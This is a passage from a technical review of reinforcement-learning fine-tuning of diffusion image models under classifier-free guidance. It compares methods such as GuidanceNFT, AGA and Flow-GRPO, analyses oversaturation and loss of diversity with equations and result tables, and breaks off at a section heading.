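It is also unclear whether the gains came from the guided penalty or the guided training images, because no run changed one without the other. The penalty is very weak. In AGA's published settings, if the unconditional prediction has not moved, a good image with $A = 1$, noised to $t = 0.5$, pulls the conditional prediction about 600 times as hard per unit of distance as the penalty pulls it back. This ratio overstates the imbalance, because pulls from different images partly cancel while the penalty keeps acting in one direction. Still, the guided images may well have mattered more than the penalty.

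*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of the reference alone. It compares three tuned versions of Wan2.1, a text-to-video model. One was tuned with no penalty towards the base model, one with a penalty towards an unguided reference, and one with a penalty towards a guided reference. All three ran without guidance at inference. On VBench, a video benchmark, the prompt-agreement score was 76.29 with no penalty, 76.18 with the unguided reference and 78.88 with the guided one. The total score was slightly higher with no penalty (84.37) than with the guided reference (84.17).

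This fits the implicit-reward account quite well. The guided reference improved something guidance is known to improve and made results slightly worse elsewhere, while the unguided reference brought no such improvement. However, Choi and colleagues pulled the tuned model's conditional prediction towards the base model's guided prediction, as Centered Reward Distillation does. AGA compares two guided predictions, so its penalty is zero before tuning and doesn't push the network to build guidance into its conditional prediction.

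### Why guided images bias DiffusionNFT's update

Liu and colleagues point to a separate problem with training on guided images. DiffusionNFT's loss uses two velocities that lie equally far on opposite sides of the old model's conditional prediction. Liu and colleagues call this prediction the reference velocity, but we call it the midpoint to avoid confusion with the penalty's reference.

At a given noisy image, let $\bar v$ be the average velocity over all the guided images that could have produced it. Let $v_{\mathrm{good}}$ and $v_{\mathrm{bad}}$ be the averages weighted by $q$ and $1-q$, where $q$ is the image's score between 0 and 1, and let $\alpha$ be the average $q$. Then

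$$\bar v = \alpha\,v_{\mathrm{good}} + (1-\alpha)\,v_{\mathrm{bad}}.$$

With $m$ for the midpoint, $d = v_\theta - v_{\mathrm{old}}$ for the update and $b = 1$, the loss at this noisy image is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,q\,\lVert d - (v - m)\rVert^2 + (1-q)\,\lVert d - (m - v)\rVert^2\,\big].$$

Expanding the squares gives $\lVert d\rVert^2$ minus twice the dot product of $d$ with $\mathbb{E}[(2q-1)(v-m)]$, plus terms without $d$. If the midpoint has an error $e$, so that $m = \bar v + e$, completing the square gives

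$$\lVert d - d^\star - (1-2\alpha)\,e\rVert^2 + \text{constant}, \qquad d^\star = 2\alpha(1-\alpha)(v_{\mathrm{good}} - v_{\mathrm{bad}}).$$

The update should be $d^\star$, which points from the bad images towards the good ones. Minimizing the loss instead gives $d^\star + (1-2\alpha)e$. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the update is 0.32 times the difference between the good and bad velocities plus 0.6 times the error $e$. The error term can turn the update in a direction unrelated to the reward. It is zero if the midpoint is exactly $\bar v$, or if $\alpha = 0.5$, because the errors in the good and bad terms then cancel.

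In guidance-free training, the old conditional prediction is a reasonable midpoint because the network learned to predict average velocities. Guided images come from a different distribution, so the conditional prediction no longer gives their average velocity. The guided prediction does not generally give it either, because a guided sampler's noisy images don't match its finished images with noise added back.

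Liu and colleagues give an example that can be solved exactly. The conditional and unconditional distributions are one-dimensional Gaussians centred on zero, with variances 1 and 4, and $w = 2$. In the convention used here, at $t = 0.75$ the conditional velocity is $0.80x$ and the guided velocity is $1.91x$. The correct midpoint for the guided images is $1.19x$, which lies between the two.

GuidanceNFT estimates the midpoint by training an auxiliary network on the current guided images, using the ordinary flow-matching loss without reward weights. It fits this network before tuning starts and refreshes it as the images change. The update still starts from the old model's prediction, and only the midpoint in the loss changes. Liu and colleagues prove that, at $b = 1$, the average squared error in the ideal update is at most the auxiliary network's avoidable prediction error.

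### Evidence that the midpoint matters

Liu and colleagues tested the unwanted term on a two-dimensional problem in which the data form a branching tree and the reward favours certain branches. They calculated the correct and incorrect updates and applied them to the sampler without training a network. With the conditional prediction as the midpoint, the unwanted term was initially 2.4 times as large as the intended update. Applied alone, it reduced the share of samples reaching the rewarded branches from 28.4% to zero. When it was applied together with the intended update, 97.4% of samples reached them, about the same as with a correct midpoint. But the samples covered only about 8 grid cells, compared with 73 for the correct midpoint. A high reward can therefore hide a loss of coverage, though the size of the effect may be different in image models.

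They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval three times, using a different midpoint each time and sampling images at $w = 4$ in every run. The table gives the average reward near the start and end of the first 100 updates. The "gap" is the mean squared difference, at a middle noise level, between the midpoint and a separately fitted network's estimate of $\bar v$.

| Midpoint | Reward, first 10 updates | Reward, last 10 updates | Gap at update 50 | Gap at update 100 |
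|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional prediction | 0.325 | 0.095 | 0.156 | 0.219 |
| Guided prediction | 0.309 | 0.019 | 5.43 | 148.06 |
| Fitted to guided images | 0.320 | 0.498 | About 0.008 | About 0.008 |

These runs changed the midpoint deliberately, so they are causal evidence that a fitted midpoint prevented collapse in this recipe, although repeated runs would make the case stronger. The relation between the size of the gap and the speed of collapse is only a correlation, and Liu and colleagues appropriately call it an association. A collapsing model produces unusual images, which could widen the gap. In the run with the guided midpoint, the ten-update average reward had fallen below 0.1 by update 41, before the first gap reported in the table.

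AGA complicates this explanation, because it also trains on guided images and uses the moving copy's conditional prediction for bad ones. When the trained model and the moving copy agree, AGA's average update contains the same unwanted term, $(1-2\alpha)e$ (with $A = 2q-1$). Yet Cao and colleagues report stable training at $w = 4.5$ for 200 to 400 steps, so a conditional midpoint evidently doesn't always cause collapse. One possible reason is that AGA's good images keep pulling the conditional prediction towards the velocities of guided images, which would reduce the error over time. AGA also gives more weight to high noise levels, where the image reveals little about the finished picture and $\alpha$ should be close to 0.5. These explanations are guesses, because neither group tested the other's method.

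### GuidanceNFT's results

In the main comparison, Liu and colleagues trained DiffusionNFT at $w = 1$ and sampled it at $w = 1$ and $w = 4$. They trained and sampled GuidanceNFT at $w = 4$.

| Training reward | Method | Sampling scale | Task accuracy | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | DiffusionNFT | 1 | 0.855 | 0.271 |
| GenEval | DiffusionNFT | 4 | 0.565 | 0.148 |
| GenEval | GuidanceNFT | 4 | 0.877 | 0.682 |
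| Text rendering | DiffusionNFT | 1 | 0.971 | −1.679 |
| Text rendering | DiffusionNFT | 4 | 0.235 | −0.919 |
| Text rendering | GuidanceNFT | 4 | 0.974 | 0.425 |

GuidanceNFT was slightly more accurate than unguided DiffusionNFT and much better on ImageReward. It still damaged general quality, since its ImageReward was below the guided base model's 0.820. The text-rendering model's GenEval score was 0.488, compared with 0.636 for the guided base model and 0.035 for unguided DiffusionNFT. The methods were much closer when trained on a mixture of three learned rewards. GuidanceNFT's combined reward was 1.528, compared with 1.519 for unguided DiffusionNFT, which had the better PickScore (23.51 against 23.24).

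The fall in text accuracy from 0.971 to 0.235 is the strongest evidence against turning guidance on after guidance-free training, but it doesn't happen in every recipe. Cao and colleagues also trained a model with DiffusionNFT on text rendering at $w = 1$, and it scored 0.89 when sampled at $w = 4.5$. They chose a checkpoint from before quality declined sharply and made one weight update per batch of images, whereas Liu and colleagues made two. This suggests that the damage depends heavily on how far and how fast the model has moved.

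To measure how much of the damage came from the unconditional prediction, Liu and colleagues ran a follow-up test in which they replaced the GenEval-tuned DiffusionNFT model's unconditional prediction with the base model's at sampling time. At $w = 4$, this narrowed the accuracy gap to GuidanceNFT from 31 points to 13, with the six GenEval tasks weighted equally. The conditional prediction was the same in both tests, so the change in the unconditional prediction must have caused this part of the loss. For the model trained on three learned rewards, the replacement closed the gap entirely. It requires no additional training, so it is a serious alternative to GuidanceNFT in that case.

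### The SiT run at a scale of 1.5

GuidanceNFT also improved SiT-XL/2, a model that generates pictures from ImageNet class names. Liu and colleagues trained DiffusionNFT at $w = 1$ and GuidanceNFT at $w = 1.5$, with PickScore as the reward. The base model's PickScore was 18.85 without guidance and 19.29 at $w = 1.5$.

| Method | Sampling scale | PickScore at update 200 | PickScore at update 400 |
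|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT | 1 | 20.16 | 18.32 |
| DiffusionNFT | 1.5 | 20.48 | 18.27 |
| GuidanceNFT | 1 | 20.38 | 21.47 |
| GuidanceNFT | 1.5 | 20.73 | 21.58 |

At $w = 1.5$, DiffusionNFT peaked at update 200 and then fell below the base model, while GuidanceNFT kept improving. Adding guidance after training can't explain this decline, because DiffusionNFT declined almost as much at $w = 1$. Restoring the base model's unconditional prediction raised the score at update 400 only slightly, from 18.27 to about 18.46. GuidanceNFT changed both the training scale and the midpoint, so separating their effects would require a DiffusionNFT run at $w = 1$ with a fitted midpoint.

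The experiment with Model Guidance is a cleaner comparison because guidance is built into the network, so both methods must train on guided images. The base model had a PickScore of 19.24. DiffusionNFT's best retained checkpoint reached 20.01, and GuidanceNFT reached 21.58.

### Objections to guided matching

A guided penalty can miss shifts in the conditional and unconditional predictions that cancel at the guidance scale used in training. Cao and colleagues consider this freedom useful, but they don't report the two shifts separately, so it is unclear whether the predictions adapted usefully or drifted. GuidanceNFT does not address this objection. Its penalty compares the trained model's prediction with the frozen model's, and for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium both appear to be conditional predictions. Its results therefore support training on guided images more than they support a guided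 reference.

Guided matching also ties training to one guidance scale. Cao and colleagues suggest choosing a scale at which the base model does well on Human Preference Score v3. They tested 1, 2, 4.5 and 6 on text rendering. Learning was faster early on at the two higher scales, but the run at 6 deteriorated after 150 steps. The base model's scores at 4.5 and 6 were nearly equal, so that measure alone would not have predicted the failure. Each run also used the same scale for training and evaluation, so the test doesn't show what happens when a user changes the scale. The SiT result is mildly reassuring, since that model lost only 0.11 PickScore points when the scale changed from 1.5 to 1, but going from 4.5 to 1 is a change seven times as large.

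AGA requires substantially more computation in training. It needs up to five predictions at each noisy image, the four that any guided penalty needs and one from the moving copy, while a guidance-free version needs three. GuidanceNFT's median time per training iteration on GenEval was 672 seconds, compared with 388 for DiffusionNFT. The GuidanceNFT figure excludes the initial fitting of the auxiliary network. Liu and colleagues reply that the auxiliary network isn't needed after training, so it adds no computation when generating images. That is true compared with ordinary guided sampling, but a model that works well at $w = 1$ needs half as many network evaluations per image.

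## Whether high guidance amplifies oversaturation and loss of diversity

Strong guidance and long reward training can each make a model produce oversaturated, near-identical images. If guidance amplifies these effects of training, that is a good reason to train without it. Guidance may instead only add its own oversaturation and loss of diversity, which users of the base model already accept and can reduce by lowering the guidance scale.

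To tell these apart, we need to know how much damage training does at each scale. Let $D$ be a measure of damage, such as the similarity between pictures made from the same prompt. The quantity of interest is

$$I = \big[D_{\text{tuned}}(w) - D_{\text{base}}(w)\big] - \big[D_{\text{tuned}}(1) - D_{\text{base}}(1)\big].$$

If $I$ is zero, the damage from guidance and the damage from training add. If $I$ is positive, guidance amplifies the damage from training, and if $I$ is negative, guidance reduces it. Comparing the tuned model with and without guidance isn't enough to determine $I$, because the base model's outputs also differ between those two guidance scales.

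### What strong guidance does to an untuned model

Peng and Ma work out which way guidance pushes a sample. For an ideal model, in the convention used here,

$$v_c - v_\varnothing = -\frac{t}{1-t}\,\nabla_x \log p(c \mid x_t),$$

where $p(c \mid x_t)$ is the probability that the prompt was $c$, given the noisy image. The sampler steps against the velocity, so guidance moves the image towards places where the prompt is easier to recognise. For the same gradient, the push is 81 times as strong at $t = 0.9$ as at $t = 0.1$, so guidance can act strongly while the sampler is still settling the layout and the main colours.

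An image can become easier to recognise while becoming less realistic. Peng and Ma prove this for clusters of data arranged in a ring. As a sample moves outwards through the requested cluster and beyond it, the probability of the right label never falls, even though real data become rarer. Similarly, a picture more orange than any real sunset might be very easy to recognise as a sunset.

Their simulations with eight clusters tested guidance at $w = 3$. When the condition allowed only one cluster, the average sample moved slightly away from the cluster's centre, and the variance was 76% lower than with the same sampler at $w = 1$. When the condition allowed two neighbouring clusters that should have received 68% and 32% of the samples, the larger one received 83%. With three equally common neighbours, the middle one received 69% instead of a third. Guidance therefore reduced variety by making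 samples within a cluster more alike and by favouring some clusters over others.

The same loss of variety appears in a real image model. Peng and Ma tested SiT-XL/2 on ImageNet and measured recall, which estimates how much of the range of real images the generated ones cover. With 50 network evaluations per image, recall fell from 0.59 at $w = 1.5$ to 0.51 at $w = 2$ and 0.45 at $w = 2.5$. Recall was only slightly lower with 20 evaluations, so finer sampling steps do not remove most of the loss. This suggests that the loss comes from the guided velocity itself.

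Cai and colleagues describe how the effect of guidance changes during sampling. At first, a guided sample moves toward a point beyond the average image for its prompt. It then approaches an enlarged version of the region that the prompt's images span. If it gets close enough to a cluster of real images, it then behaves almost as it would without guidance. An ideal guided model could therefore produce realistic images that still cover too narrow a range.

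Real networks make errors, and guidance can magnify them. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *CFG-Zero* that guidance sends samples in the wrong direction when a network is undertrained. After 80 epochs of training on ImageNet, their model made better images if the sampler skipped its first guided step. By 160 epochs, skipping the step no longer helped. Reward tuning could bring back some of this problem because it changes the network's predictions without requiring them to remain accurate average velocities.

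### Where the harsh colours come from

Oversaturation seems to be partly separate from the loss of diversity. *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that methods for restoring diversity at high guidance scales still produce oversaturated images, so it introduces a separate correction for oversaturation, called APG.

Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, attribute oversaturation to a build-up of redundant low-frequency information (broad areas of colour and brightness, rather than edges and fine texture). Their method detects where this information is redundant and gives it less weight. It reduced oversaturation in several models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, since weakening broad areas of colour would probably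 make an image less saturated whatever the cause.

Peng and Ma measured the saturation of images generated by the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 5,000 prompts, on a scale from 0 for grey to 1 for pure colour. They compared ordinary guidance with their method, which limits how far guidance extrapolates the model's current estimate of the finished image.

| Guidance scale | Saturation, ordinary | ImageReward, ordinary | Recall, ordinary | Saturation, limited | ImageReward, limited |
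|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.301 | 0.648 | 0.446 | 0.223 | 0.592 |
| 5 | 0.407 | 0.710 | 0.423 | 0.227 | 0.754 |
| 7 | 0.492 | 0.433 | 0.421 | 0.229 | 0.803 |
| 9 | 0.555 | −0.030 | 0.451 | 0.230 | 0.826 |

With ordinary guidance, saturation nearly doubled between $w = 3$ and $w = 9$ while recall hardly changed, which is further evidence that oversaturation and loss of diversity can occur separately. However, recall here compares images from thousands of prompts with real photographs, so it could miss a loss of variety among images made from one prompt.

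Peng and Ma used only 10 network evaluations per image, far fewer than the model's default 40 steps would need, so the exact saturation values may not apply at normal settings. The trend is still clear.

### How reward training could make it worse

Suppose the training loss $L$ depends on the guided prediction, and let $g$ be its gradient with respect to that prediction. Since $v_w = w\,v_c + (1-w)\,v_\varnothing$, the chain rule gives

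$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_c} = w\,g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_\varnothing} = (1-w)\,g.$$

At $w = 4.5$, guidance multiplies the conditional prediction by 4.5 and the unconditional prediction by −3.5. If the reward is higher for vivid colours, training pushes the conditional prediction towards vivid images and the unconditional prediction towards dull ones. Because the unconditional prediction has a negative weight, both changes make the final image more vivid.

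If the two predictions could move independently, a gradient step of size $\eta$ would change the guided prediction by

$$-\eta\,\big(w^2 + (w-1)^2\big)\,g.$$

The factor in brackets is 1 without guidance, 5 at $w = 2$ and 32.5 at $w = 4.5$. Such a step also changes the gap between the two predictions by $-\eta(2w-1)g$, or $-8\eta g$ at $w = 4.5$. Later raising the scale from 4.5 to 7 would add 2.5 times that change, increasing the factor from 32.5 to 52.5.

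There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect in practice:

- The two predictions share the same network weights. A general preference for brighter colours would apply to almost every prompt, so it could easily move both predictions equally, and guidance does not amplify such a change.
- Common optimisers such as AdamW divide each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. Multiplying every gradient by the same number then has little effect on the size of the update.
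- Clipping can limit how far the guided prediction moves before the trainer collects new images, whatever the guidance scale.
- Some methods never send the reward gradient through the unconditional prediction. In the method of Cao and colleagues, for example, the reward term updates only the conditional one.

The argument also depends on which images the reward model scores highly. In Peng and Ma's results, ImageReward rose slightly as ordinary guidance went from 3 to 5, then fell sharply as the colours became more saturated. With limited guidance, it kept rising while saturation stayed almost constant. High ImageReward scores therefore don't seem to require very saturated colours, and using ImageReward as a training reward might even discourage them. This is only a correlation, because the two methods also change other features of the images.

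Training a model on its own guided images can degrade it even without a reward. *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025) includes an experiment in which Stable Diffusion 1.5 was repeatedly trained on images it had generated, all given the same positive weight regardless of quality. With a guidance scale of 4, the images became highly saturated and developed sharp geometric artefacts, while at a scale of 2 they became blurry. Both runs broke down into abstract patterns after a few hundred epochs.

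This is a clear example of guidance artefacts compounding during training. However, the blur at $w = 2$ shows that the result is not always oversaturation. There was also no run at $w = 1$, so the experiment doesn't measure how much damage repeated training on a model's own images does without guidance.

The result also may not apply to methods that compare images with each other. When every image has a positive weight, the network learns to copy flaws that all the images share. A method that rewards above-average images and penalises below-average ones gets little direct signal from a flaw they all have. The flaw could still grow if images with more of it received higher rewards.

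### Training at three guidance scales

McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, ran the most direct test of whether guidance and reward training interact. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with both Flow-GRPO and their own method at $w = 1$, $w = 2$ and $w = 4.5$, and evaluated each model at the scale used to train it.

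Finite Difference Flow Optimization generates two images from the same starting noise, adding slightly different random noise to each along the way. The images usually share a layout but differ in some details. A reward model scores both, and the trainer adjusts the velocities along both sampling paths towards the better image. The update is proportional to the difference in reward, with a correction for how different the images are. Flow-GRPO instead reinforces the random noise that preceded a good image, and much of that noise has nothing to do with the reward.

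The reward in this experiment combined PickScore with a score for matching the prompt. McAllister and colleagues used a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to check whether each image matched its caption. They converted the model's preference for "yes" over "no" into a score from 0 to 100, divided it by 10 and added it to PickScore.

They checked the results with measures that were not part of the reward. OneIG-Bench separately scored prompt alignment and diversity, using four images for each of 1,120 prompts. Human Preference Score v2, an earlier version of the preference model discussed above, estimated how much people would like the images.

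With both training methods, higher guidance improved alignment and preference but reduced diversity further. The differences between the three guidance scales were very large before training and narrowed as training went on. McAllister and colleagues present these results as curves, without a table of values for each scale.

Without guidance, the base model's images were varied but poor. Guidance made them much better but much less varied, and gave them a distinctive low-detail look. Reward training without guidance produced images with similar alignment and diversity to the guided base model's, but more detail. Adding guidance to both training and sampling simplified the images, slightly reduced their diversity and gave them what McAllister and colleagues call a "characteristic, high-contrast look".

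They concluded that the usefulness of guidance after this kind of training is debatable, especially given the extra computation it requires. In a side-by-side comparison at equal diversity, they found that reward training without guidance gave much more detailed images than guidance on the base model. This is a reasonable argument for training without guidance when the reward covers both appearance and prompt alignment, though the judgement about detail comes from looking at example images.

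### An added cost or an amplified one?

After training, the guided models were still less diverse than the unguided ones and had higher contrast, which supports an added harm from guidance. But the diversity gap between them narrowed, whereas it should have widened if guidance amplified the loss of diversity from training. $I$ is therefore negative for diversity when we measure the loss in points.

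The guided base model starts with much less diversity to lose, so a narrowing gap between the guided and unguided models doesn't mean guidance protects diversity. In an invented example, training lowers an unguided model's diversity score from 40 to 24 and a guided model's from 20 to 10. The gap narrows from 20 points to 14, even though the guided model loses 50% of its diversity and the unguided one loses only 40%.

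The runs may also have learned different amounts. McAllister and colleagues report that reward training had a limited effect on images when guidance was on, mainly adding a little background detail. Separately, they found that their method and Flow-GRPO lost diversity at about the same rate when they compared models with equal rewards. If diversity loss mostly follows reward gain, a guided model that gains less reward would also lose less diversity. Comparing the guidance scales after an equal gain in reward would therefore be better than comparing them after an equal number of epochs.

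Finally, the training scale and the evaluation scale always changed together. A low diversity score at $w = 4.5$ could come from training at that scale, from sampling the test images at that scale, or from both. Sampling each of the three trained models at all three scales would separate these effects without further training.

This experiment did not use the divergence penalty. McAllister and colleagues turned it off unless they stated otherwise, because it can hide differences between training methods, and they do not mention turning it on for the guidance comparison. The results therefore don't show whether a penalty would work better with or without guidance.

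### Oversaturation without guidance

Reward training can oversaturate images even without guidance. In runs at $w = 1$, McAllister and colleagues found that their method's image quality peaked at about 200 epochs. With much longer training, diversity fell and the colours became steadily more saturated.

PickScore also began to fall once the colours were extremely saturated, even though it was part of the reward. The later stages of this drift therefore can't be explained simply by PickScore being higher for vivid colours. The prompt-matching score may have been higher for stronger colours, or the updates may have carried the model further in a direction that once improved both scores. McAllister and colleagues did not test either explanation.

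In Flow-GRPO's long runs without guidance, the images instead developed grid-like patterns and stripes, which could be severe at one epoch and gone five epochs later. The style also changed suddenly, and at some epochs most prompts produced simple, cartoon-like pictures. Even with the same reward and base model, the damage can evidently differ greatly between training methods.

Noise settings can also change the contrast. McAllister and colleagues tried several ways of adding random noise to their image pairs, all without guidance and with the same combined reward. After 200 epochs, one setting gave excessively high contrast and exposure. With the usual noise, giving some sampling steps more weight than others in the update made the images consistently too dark, with somewhat lower contrast. High contrast alone therefore doesn't show that guidance is the cause.

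The choice of reward affected diversity too. In the unguided runs, PickScore alone reduced diversity fastest and the prompt-matching score alone reduced it slowest. PickScore may therefore have contributed as much as guidance to Flow-GRPO's earlier collapse onto a single style, which happened with PickScore as the reward and no penalty.

### Turning guidance on after training

The evidence for an interaction is stronger for models trained without guidance and then sampled with it. Liu and colleagues, who developed GuidanceNFT, evaluated the base model and models tuned with DiffusionNFT at sampling scales of $w = 1$ and $w = 4$. Only the sampling scale changed, so subtracting the base model's score from a tuned model's score at each scale shows how much tuning helped or hurt.

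| Training reward | Measure | Change from tuning, sampled at $w=1$ | Change from tuning, sampled at $w=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | PickScore | +1.01 | −1.19 |
| GenEval | ImageReward | +0.87 | −0.67 |
| GenEval | Aesthetics | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Text rendering | PickScore | −1.08 | −2.17 |
| Text rendering | ImageReward | −1.09 | −1.74 |
| Text rendering | Aesthetics | −0.78 | −0.66 |
| Three learned rewards | PickScore | +2.82 | +0.61 |
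| Three learned rewards | ImageReward | +1.99 | +0.59 |
| Three learned rewards | Aesthetics | +0.62 | +0.15 |

For the GenEval model, tuning improved PickScore and ImageReward without guidance but lowered both with guidance. Because the change reverses direction, it reflects a real interaction between this tuned model and the guidance scale and can't be a side effect of how the scores are scaled.

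The results for the other two models are less clear. Tuning on text rendering reduced PickScore and ImageReward more at $w = 4$, but reduced the aesthetics score slightly less. The model tuned on three learned rewards improved at both scales. Its gains may have been smaller at $w = 4$ because the guided base model was already good.

Liu and colleagues also show the effect in their two-dimensional tree example. DiffusionNFT moved the samples towards the rewarded branches. When they then added guidance, many samples ended up off the tree, where there were no real data.

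These results are a reason to be careful about changing the guidance scale after training, but they don't show that training at a high scale is harmful. When Liu and colleagues both trained and sampled at $w = 4$ with GuidanceNFT, tuning on GenEval lowered ImageReward by only 0.14. GuidanceNFT also corrected the bias that had made ordinary DiffusionNFT collapse on guided images, so matching the scales may not fully explain why the drop was small.

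Liu and colleagues found a similar result for diversity in text generation. They tuned ELF-B, a language model with guidance built into its predictions, with DiffusionNFT and GuidanceNFT, both at a guidance scale of 3. The DiffusionNFT run eventually produced repetitive text, while the GuidanceNFT run's output stayed varied. Since both runs used the same scale, high guidance alone does not make a loss of diversity inevitable. However, text generation differs greatly from image generation, and the comparison included no unguided run.

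None of the measures in the table tracks colour saturation or variety among images from one prompt. ImageReward might fall because of harsh colours, missing objects or distorted shapes, and the score does not show which. Applying Peng and Ma's saturation measure to the base and tuned models at both scales would measure $I$ for oversaturation directly. Measuring how much several images from each prompt differ would do the same for diversity.

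### What a penalty does to diversity

In a separate experiment without guidance, McAllister and colleagues tested a divergence penalty on the squared distance between the tuned and base models' velocities, using Flow-GRPO's default coefficient of 0.04. The penalty clearly preserved more diversity for both training methods but lowered prompt alignment and preference scores. Their own method would need a smaller coefficient to best balance diversity against those scores.

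A guided reference would start with less variety, and even a perfect penalty for diverging from it could only prevent further loss. Recovering the variety that guidance had already removed would require a lower guidance scale in the reference or a reward for diversity.

Cao and colleagues point out that a penalty at $w = 1$ leaves the guided prediction unconstrained, so the experiment does not show whether the penalty protects diversity equally well at other sampling scales. Repeating the experiment with guided references would require adjusting the penalty coefficient for each scale. Otherwise, an apparent benefit of guidance might come only from a stronger penalty.

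## How much of the drift is guidance the model has absorbed

People disagree about why a model tuned without guidance can end up far from its base. The drift may be reward hacking, or the model may have learned to do in one network pass what guidance does in two. In the second case, much of the drift would be an improvement that users of the base model already get by leaving guidance on. The cause matters because a stronger penalty for drifting from the unguided base would limit reward hacking but would also stop the model from absorbing guidance.

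### The claim that tuning distils guidance

Flow-GRPO (Liu et al.) bases its advice to turn off classifier-free guidance (CFG) on the claim that reinforcement learning "effectively performs CFG distillation". The only evidence in its code repository is the reward curves from runs without guidance. verl-omni's guide to Flow-GRPO repeats the claim without adding evidence. DiffusionNFT (Zheng et al.) makes a weaker claim, that tuning can learn or substitute for what guidance does, and also relies on scores as evidence.

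Distillation usually has the narrower meaning of learning from an explicit target, as guidance-distilled models such as FLUX.1-dev do. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a procedure in which a student network learns by regression to match an existing model's guided output. Li and colleagues note that other methods build in guidance of one fixed strength. Either way, anyone can check how closely the student matches the target.

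Guidance-free reward tuning has no such target, so the model learns to reproduce guidance only if doing so happens to raise the reward.

### Guided scores without guided images

Guidance improves many scores at once, so a model that had absorbed it should also improve on measures outside its training reward. As a rough check, we can use the GuidanceNFT experiments, in which Liu and colleagues scored Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and three models tuned with DiffusionNFT, all without guidance. The table gives each model's gain over the unguided base as a percentage of the base's gain from guidance at $w = 4$, so a model at 100% matches the guided base. CLIPScore measures how well an image agrees with its prompt.

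| Measure | Tuned on GenEval | Tuned on text rendering | Tuned on three learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 162% (training reward) | −70% | 110% |
| Text rendering | 77% | 205% (training reward) | 92% |
| CLIPScore | 72% | −52% | 113% (training reward) |
| Human Preference Score v2.1 | 45% | −81% | 173% (training reward) |
| Aesthetics | −40% | −298% | 235% |

The model tuned on three learned rewards offers some evidence that models absorb guidance during tuning. Without guidance, it scored close to the guided base on both GenEval (0.671 against 0.636) and text rendering (0.497 against 0.532), though it was trained on neither. The model tuned on GenEval also improved at text rendering, from 0.113 to 0.434. These gains could come from absorbed guidance or from a general improvement in following prompts.

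The text-rendering model is a counterexample, because it scored worse than even the unguided base on every measure except its own reward. So whether tuning produces anything like guidance depends on the reward.

A tuned model could match the guided base on every score and still produce different images, such as the more detailed ones McAllister and colleagues got from tuning without guidance. They also saw the gap between guidance scales narrow, which is consistent with the model having absorbed guidance but might have other causes. A better test would be to generate many images per prompt with both the guided base and the unguided tuned model, then compare the two sets directly.

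Passaro and colleagues pointed out that the networks' predictions can change when the distribution of images does not, so comparing the predictions is an even stricter test.

### One set of weights, three distances

Let $G = v_c - v_\varnothing$ be the gap between the base model's conditional and unconditional predictions. A model that had distilled guidance perfectly at $w = 4.5$ would have the conditional prediction $v_c + 3.5\,G$, which is the case where an unguided penalty reports a squared distance of $12.25\,\lVert G\rVert^2$. Other comparisons give very different figures for the same weights:

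- Compared with the base at $w = 4.5$, the distance is zero.
- If the pipeline applies guidance at 4.5 to both models, and tuning left the unconditional prediction unchanged, the shift is $4.5 \times 3.5 = 15.75$ times $G$. The squared distance is then about 248 times $\lVert G\rVert^2$.

Without guidance, this model produces the same images as the guided base, so none of the figure of 12.25 comes from reward hacking. The figure of 248 does reflect a real change, because turning guidance back on at 4.5 would apply it twice, for an effective scale of 20.25.

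### A one-dimensional example

The same confusion can arise with the endpoint KL. Let the conditional distribution be a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, and the unconditional one a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4. Set $w = 3$. The usual reweighting formula then gives a guided density proportional to $p_c^3 / p_\varnothing^2$. For Gaussians, the inverse variances combine with the same weights:

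$$\frac{1}{\text{variance}} = 3\cdot 1 - 2\cdot\tfrac14 = 2.5, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{3\cdot 1 - 2\cdot 0}{2.5} = 1.2.$$

The idealised guided density therefore has mean 1.2 and variance 0.4. Its KL divergence from the conditional distribution is

$$\tfrac12\left(0.4 + 0.2^2 - 1 - \ln 0.4\right) \approx 0.18 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural. No reward has been applied yet, but a model that reproduced this density would already be 0.18 nats from its unguided base.

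Bradley and Nakkiran proved that guided sampling does not generally produce the idealised density. Liu and colleagues also cite analyses by Chidambaram and colleagues (2024) and by Jiang and Ma (2026) that distinguish the two. In this example the guided velocity is linear in $x$, so the samples stay Gaussian and we can calculate exactly what a deterministic sampler with perfect predictions produces.

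| Distribution | Mean | Variance | KL divergence from the conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Idealised guided density | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Deterministic guided sampler | 1.5 | 0.0625 | 1.04 |

The actual divergence is almost six times the idealised one. A team that measured 1.04 nats of drift and used the formula to estimate guidance's share would wrongly attribute most of the drift to the reward. The guided reference should therefore come from running the sampler.

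### Separating guidance from the rest of the shift

A direct test is to split the conditional shift $\delta_c$ into a part along the base model's guidance direction and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$\delta_c = \tau\,G + R, \qquad \tau = \frac{\delta_c\cdot G}{\lVert G\rVert^2}.$$

Adding $\tau G$ to the base model's conditional prediction gives its guided prediction at a scale of $1+\tau$. If $\tau$ were 3.5 with no remainder, the network would have fully absorbed guidance at a scale of 4.5. A negative $\tau$ would mean that tuning had moved the prediction in the opposite direction to guidance.

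The squared distance between the tuned model's conditional prediction and the base model at a scale $w_{\text{ref}}$ is

$$\big(\tau - (w_{\text{ref}}-1)\big)^2\lVert G\rVert^2 + \lVert R\rVert^2.$$

A team can therefore run the test by comparing the unguided tuned model with the base at several guidance scales. The distance is smallest at $w_{\text{ref}} = 1+\tau$, where it equals the squared length of the remainder. The comparison needs only three network predictions at each noisy image.

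### What the projection shows for real models

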